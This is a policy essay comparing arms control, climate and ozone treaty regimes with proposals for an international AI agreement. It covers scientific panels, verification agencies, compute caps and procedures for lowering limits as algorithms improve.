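Advocates of AI agreements can take some confidence from this record. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared, and inspections confirmed that Iran kept to the strict limits of the 2015 agreement while it held. The climate regime has never enforced a target, yet emissions growth has slowed and forecasts of warming have come down. An AI agreement would also start with advantages that neither regime had. Two governments have jurisdiction over nearly all frontier developers, and both can restrict supplies of some inputs that other countries need to build AI, a form of enforcement close to trade policy.

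The same facts can support a sceptical view. The superpowers cut their arsenals when their rivalry ended, and the last treaty lapsed when rivalry returned. Governments would be negotiating over AI amid renewed rivalry. Thirty-four years after the climate convention, emissions are still near their record. The NPT asked most of its members to forgo weapons they did not want, whereas Washington and Beijing both want advanced AI and want to lead in it. A sceptic would therefore expect them to sign only agreements that constrain them little, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, and to comply with those faithfully.

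The evidence cannot settle the argument, because there are only two regimes and each owes much to outside events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union and the falling price of solar power. The nuclear record is more encouraging for rules that stop new countries from acquiring dangerous AI than for limits on the two leading countries, since the NPT has outlasted the bilateral ceilings. Even for those rules the comparison is imperfect, because a country needs years and large plants to make a bomb but can copy published model weights in a day.

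Military enforcement is a poor model for governing frontier AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The attacks on nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran show that such threats can be credible, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. A country that sabotaged data centres in the United States or China would be attacking a nuclear power.

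Governments could make the effect of an AI agreement easier to judge than the effects of arms control and climate agreements. Before talks began, each developer could give a neutral body its plans for the next two years, including the size and dates of its largest training runs. The body could then compare later runs with these plans. Anthropic's postponed run allows no such comparison. Developers would have a reason to exaggerate their plans so that ordinary delays looked like restraint, the equivalent of "hot air" in climate agreements. The body could partly check the plans against orders for chips and electricity, which are placed months or years in advance.

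## Combining a scientific panel with a verification agency

A body that compared developers' plans with their later training runs could show whether an AI agreement was changing what developers did, but not whether the agreed limit still prevented them from building dangerous systems. AI research can make a limit obsolete within months, so several proposals combine a scientific panel with a verification agency.

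Creating both bodies achieves little unless the panel's findings affect the limits the agency enforces. In the loosest arrangement, the panel only informs governments, as the IPCC does. In a tighter one, its report obliges governments to reconsider the limits by a fixed date. In the tightest, a finding changes the limit unless governments act to stop it. A tighter link produces a faster response but gives governments more reason to try to control the scientists.

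### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze the use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989 and required cuts of 20 per cent by 1993 and 50 per cent by 1998.

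Ozone science was still unfinished when countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Chemists understood how chlorine destroys ozone, but measurements had not yet shown a clear worldwide loss, and some scientists attributed the Antarctic hole to air currents or the solar cycle. Research aircraft were collecting the decisive evidence while the diplomats met, and NASA announced the first results two weeks after the signing. Ozone science was therefore at roughly the same stage as climate science in 1990, with a known mechanism and agreed measurements but no proof that people had caused the observed change.

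The protocol made up for this by requiring governments to review its limits at least every four years from 1990, and to convene expert panels a year before each review. The first panels reported in 1989 that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In London in June 1990, governments replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. After the next assessment found ozone losses over populated regions in spring and summer, governments moved the date to 1996 for rich countries. These adjustments took effect six months after notification, without new ratification. The panels did not change the limits, but they reported to governments that had a scheduled review and could change the limits quickly.

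The fast procedure works only for chemicals already covered by the protocol. Adding a new group requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. Governments agreed in 2016 to include hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, and the United States ratified that amendment only in 2022. An AI treaty with the same rules could lower a compute limit quickly but would need an amendment to cover a training method that the limit did not count.

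Negotiators also had a common unit. They weighted each tonne of a chemical by its power to destroy ozone, with CFC-11 counting as 1 and halon 1301, a fire-fighting gas, as 10. This made it easy to convert new findings into new limits. No similar weights exist for the different ways of using compute to make an AI model more capable.

Other provisions of the Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to join. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990, so staying out meant losing customers. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid their additional costs of switching to other chemicals. Rich countries promised the fund $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

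The producers changed their position too. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation for years but supported an international limit from September 1986. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Eleven days later, a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were largely responsible for the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. They made up only about 2 per cent of its sales, and it expected to sell the substitutes. AI developers would have much more to lose from a limit on their main product.

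The Montreal Protocol ties its limits closely to science, but its monitoring is weak. It has no inspectorate, and governments report their own production. Independent scientists exposed the banned CFC-11 emissions in China by measuring the air. The effort to ban nuclear tests, by contrast, produced strong monitoring but a weak link between science and limits.

### The test-ban network

In July and August 1958, scientists from the United States, Britain, France, Canada, the Soviet Union and three of its allies met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. This Conference of Experts designed a network of about 180 posts, some on ships, to detect sound waves, radio signals, radioactive debris and tremors. The experts expected the network to detect explosions of one to five kilotons with good probability. Underground tests were hard to identify because their tremors resemble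 those of small earthquakes. The experts estimated that the network would record 20 to 100 suspicious events a year, at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, that only a site visit could explain.

The 1958 findings relied on data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion. American tests that October showed that such explosions produced weaker tremors than the scientists had assumed, which meant that many more earthquakes would look like explosions. American scientists also calculated that a bomb exploded in a large cavern might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. By then the treaty talks had begun, and the Soviet delegation refused to reopen the findings. When the two sides' scientists met again in late 1959 to study the new data, they could not agree on what it meant.

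The diplomats still had to agree on the number of inspections. By early 1963 Washington had reduced its demand to seven a year, and Moscow had offered three. They also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search. The gap was hard to close because Soviet leaders regarded inspections as spying, and many US senators would have opposed any treaty that relied on them. The 1963 ban therefore left out underground tests, and the nuclear powers later carried out well over a thousand of them.

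From 1976 an expert group under the disarmament conference in Geneva developed ways to exchange earthquake records and tested them in international exercises. When governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they already had a tested design for its seismic monitoring network. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are currently missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

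A preparatory organisation in Vienna has nevertheless built most of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. The network detected all six North Korean tests. The organisation sends data and analyses to its member states, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion. It cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. The network makes it much harder to test in secret, but it does not stop open tests, and no treaty in force bans testing underground.

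For AI, the experience suggests that governments could fund verification research before they agree on a limit, and that they should not base a treaty on one early estimate of what inspectors can detect. The Geneva negotiators, unlike the ozone negotiators, had no agreed way to revise an estimate once it had become a bargaining position.

### The AI proposals part by part

Lewis Ho, Trager and nine colleagues set out four possible institutions in 2023. A commission would assess the evidence, a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership would spread access to AI, and a joint project would research safety. They named the ozone treaty's scientific panel as one model for the commission. But they described the institutions separately and did not specify how a finding by the commission would change a standard. They recognised that standard-setting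 is slow and suggested that the governance organisation work with faster expert bodies. Countries could encourage others to join by refusing to import AI from places without adequate regulation, much as they can refuse flights from countries that fail to meet aviation standards.

The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It also proposed a standards exchange, a network and a fund to help poorer countries, and a small UN office. It did not recommend an agency, but thought that one with powers to monitor and enforce might become necessary if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

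*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) draws on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, Miotti and Wasil want members to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold. The review also finds that treaty proposals generally favour lower thresholds than existing laws.

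Al Ramiah and colleagues would back their expert panel with regulators who can revise the limit quickly and an inspection agency like the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The panel would adjust the limit using a broad set of performance tests. Because these tests are imprecise, the plan includes a large safety margin.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, links scientific assessment and verification most closely. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Some models that developers had already released in 2025 took four or five times the higher limit to train. A technical body would coordinate verification and propose changes to the limits,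 supervised by a council initially made up of the United States and China. Either country could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes mainly from Chinese institutions, with contributors from several other countries. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The proposal would give the UN panel a role in classifying risks, with experts discussing routine risks and national leaders handling the most serious. In the longer term, a UN platform would set standards and have some power to oversee them. The proposal also calls for emergency measures such as suspending dangerous research,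 but sets no threshold for using them.

| Proposal | Who assesses | Who sets limits | Who monitors | What a finding does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Trager and colleagues | Commission | Governance organisation | Possibly the same organisation | Informs |
| UN advisory body | Scientific panel | No one; governments hold a dialogue | No one yet | Informs |
| Miotti and Wasil | Not the focus of the plan | Member states | A treaty body | Feeds a yearly review |
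| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Expert panel | Regulators, on the panel's advice | Inspectorate | Prompts a quick revision |
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body | Technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Technical body and both governments | Can change a limit for 30 days |
| World Internet Conference | UN panel | UN platform, in the longer term | UN platform, in the longer term | Raises the level of the talks |

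The two most ambitious plans have opposite political weaknesses. China officially favours a leading role for the UN in AI governance, but the United States objects to international authority over AI. A council with two vetoes would suit the United States better, but every other country would have to accept limits it had no vote on.

### What exists in late 2026

Governments have set up the loosest arrangement, a scientific panel whose findings are discussed in a forum where all UN members can exchange views but cannot adopt binding rules. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its preliminary report that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 to discuss the report, five days after it came out. It meets again in May 2027.

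Frontier AI has no inspectorate and no agreed limit for one to verify. If the panel reported that a particular kind of training run had become dangerous, no government would be obliged to meet about it, let alone stop the run. The General Assembly could only recommend such a duty, since its resolutions do not bind states on matters of this kind. Obliging governments to act on the panel's findings would require a treaty.

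### When the limit stops working

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap training runs at 10²⁵ operations, and scientists estimate that a model able to break into well-protected computer systems without help would need 10²⁶. The cap then has a tenfold safety margin. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, a margin of *M* lasts ln *M* ÷ ln *g* years. If *g* is 3, a tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years. The uncertainty in Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 3.9 years.

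Eighteen months into the agreement, the panel reports that the dangerous ability now requires only about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. No developer has reached it yet, but if the requirement keeps falling at the same rate, one could do so legally in about seven months. Restoring the tenfold margin would require lowering the limit to about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

The panel could not wait for a model to demonstrate the dangerous ability, because its developer would then already have the weights and someone might steal them. It would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much compute the latest models needed to pass a set of harmless tests that once required 10²⁵ operations. If that figure had fallen fivefold, the panel would assume that the compute needed for the dangerous ability had fallen by about as much. That assumption could be wrong, since a new method might help with hacking much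 more than with the harmless tests.

How quickly a lower limit could take effect depends on the treaty's procedure.

| Procedure | Time until the new limit applies | Fall in the compute needed in that time, at *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order by the head of the agency, after 67 days of checking | About 2 months | 1.2-fold |
| Special meeting within three months, then the ozone treaty's six-month wait | 9 months | 2.3-fold |
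| The procedure that added Novichok agents to the chemical weapons lists | 20 months | 6-fold |
| Waiting for a four-year review | Up to 4 years | 81-fold |

Only the provisional order would arrive within the seven months. Issuing it would require several people to act in turn, and the treaty would have to set their deadlines in advance.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
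| Report a warning result | The developer | Its score on an agreed test and the compute it used | 7 days |
| Repeat the test | Inspectors from both countries, at the developer's site | The model itself, which stays there | 30 days |
| Judge whether the limit still works | Technical panel | The confirmed result and the trend across developers | 30 days |
| Lower the limit provisionally | Head of the agency | The panel's finding | Same day |
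| Confirm, change or cancel the new limit | The two governments | The panel's public summary and secret annex | 90 days |

A developer would have little reason to report a result that would restrict its own next model, so inspectors would have to run the agreed test themselves on a sample of models. The treaty would also need a rule for training runs already in progress. If developers could finish them, each would start a large run as soon as it heard that the panel was meeting. Pausing all runs above the new limit would prevent this. Developers could still get around the new limit by continuing to train models they had built legally under the earlier, higher one. Scher and colleagues address a similar problem by capping further training of models that predate their proposed agreement at 10²³ operations.

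Licensing chips could help apply a new limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a system in which each chip may carry out a set number of operations before its owner needs a new licence. If the limit fell, the agency could issue licences for fewer operations at the next renewal. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version based on updates to the chips' built-in software could be ready within a year, but someone with enough resources might tamper with it.

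The hardest case is a disagreement between the two governments after the 90 days. If the provisional limit lapsed, as in the 30-day rule of Scher and colleagues, either government could bring back the old limit, which the panel considered dangerous, by refusing to confirm the new one. If the provisional limit stayed in force until both agreed to lift it, either could hold back the other's developers indefinitely. The country with more chips would lose more from an indefinite limit, and it might suspect its rival of supporting the finding for commercial reasons. A compromise would let either government extend the provisional limit once, for another 90 days, while the panel repeated its tests. After that, a government that still rejected the finding could withdraw from the treaty, and no procedure could prevent this.

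Scher and colleagues would rather keep the margin from shrinking. Their treaty would restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. If this reduced *g* from 3 to 1.2, a tenfold margin would last more than 12 years. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, and would monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Governments would then be policing ideas as well as data centres, which would be much more intrusive. Such a ban would be hard to reconcile with academic freedom, and researchers could break it with little equipment.

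### Politicised science

If scientists' findings changed the rules directly, governments would have more reason to choose scientists who favoured their position. At the 1959 meeting in Geneva, for example, the dispute over the data followed national lines once the number of inspections depended on it. In the 1980s the US government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the Soviet test site carried tremors better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looked larger there. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, which helped both accept a method of verification.

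The ozone panels were influential but had no power to set limits. They reported on the state of the atmosphere and on which substances industry could replace, and governments chose the phase-out dates. Ho, Trager and their colleagues similarly want a clear buffer between experts and policymakers. In the AI example, the panel would need some influence over the limit because a full negotiation would take too long, but its role could be limited to reporting how much compute the latest models needed to pass agreed tests. The treaty would specify in advance how far the limit should fall in response to those findings. Governments would then do most of their arguing over the tests and the formula before signing, when neither side knew which country a later finding would hurt.

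### Secret evidence

A panel whose evidence was secret would struggle to convince the public. In 2011 the IAEA published an account of possible nuclear weapons work in Iran that drew partly on intelligence from member states. Iran dismissed the intelligence documents as forgeries, and the agency could not show Iran all of them because the countries that supplied them had objected. Governments that already distrusted Iran believed the account, and Iran's supporters did not.

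The problem would be smaller for a treaty between two countries, because inspectors from both could run the same test on the same model and neither government would have to rely on the other's intelligence. The panel could publish the trend in results on harmless tests, which outside researchers could check against openly available models, and keep the hacking or biology tests in a secret annex. Other countries would still have to accept part of the finding on trust.

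### A universal panel and a treaty between two powers

The UN panel serves every member state, but the most plausible inspections would be between two, the United States and China. The United States would be very unlikely to let the panel set limits for American companies. A joint American-Chinese committee would be more acceptable to Washington and could see confidential data, but other countries would have no reason to believe that it was protecting them rather than the two powers' lead in AI.

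Nuclear governance has had the same mismatch. The IAEA inspected civilian plants under a nearly universal treaty, while Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles. For AI, the UN panel could publish general findings, such as how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling. The joint committee could then apply those findings to particular models and send the UN a summary each time it changed a limit. If the two bodies disagreed, other governments could at least ask the two powers to explain why.

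Even a treaty between two powers would depend on others. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a UN member and could not join a treaty open only to recognised states. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. They suggest that Taiwan could similarly declare itself bound by an AI agreement and admit inspectors. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would have to tolerate this as one of the two governments in charge of the agreement.
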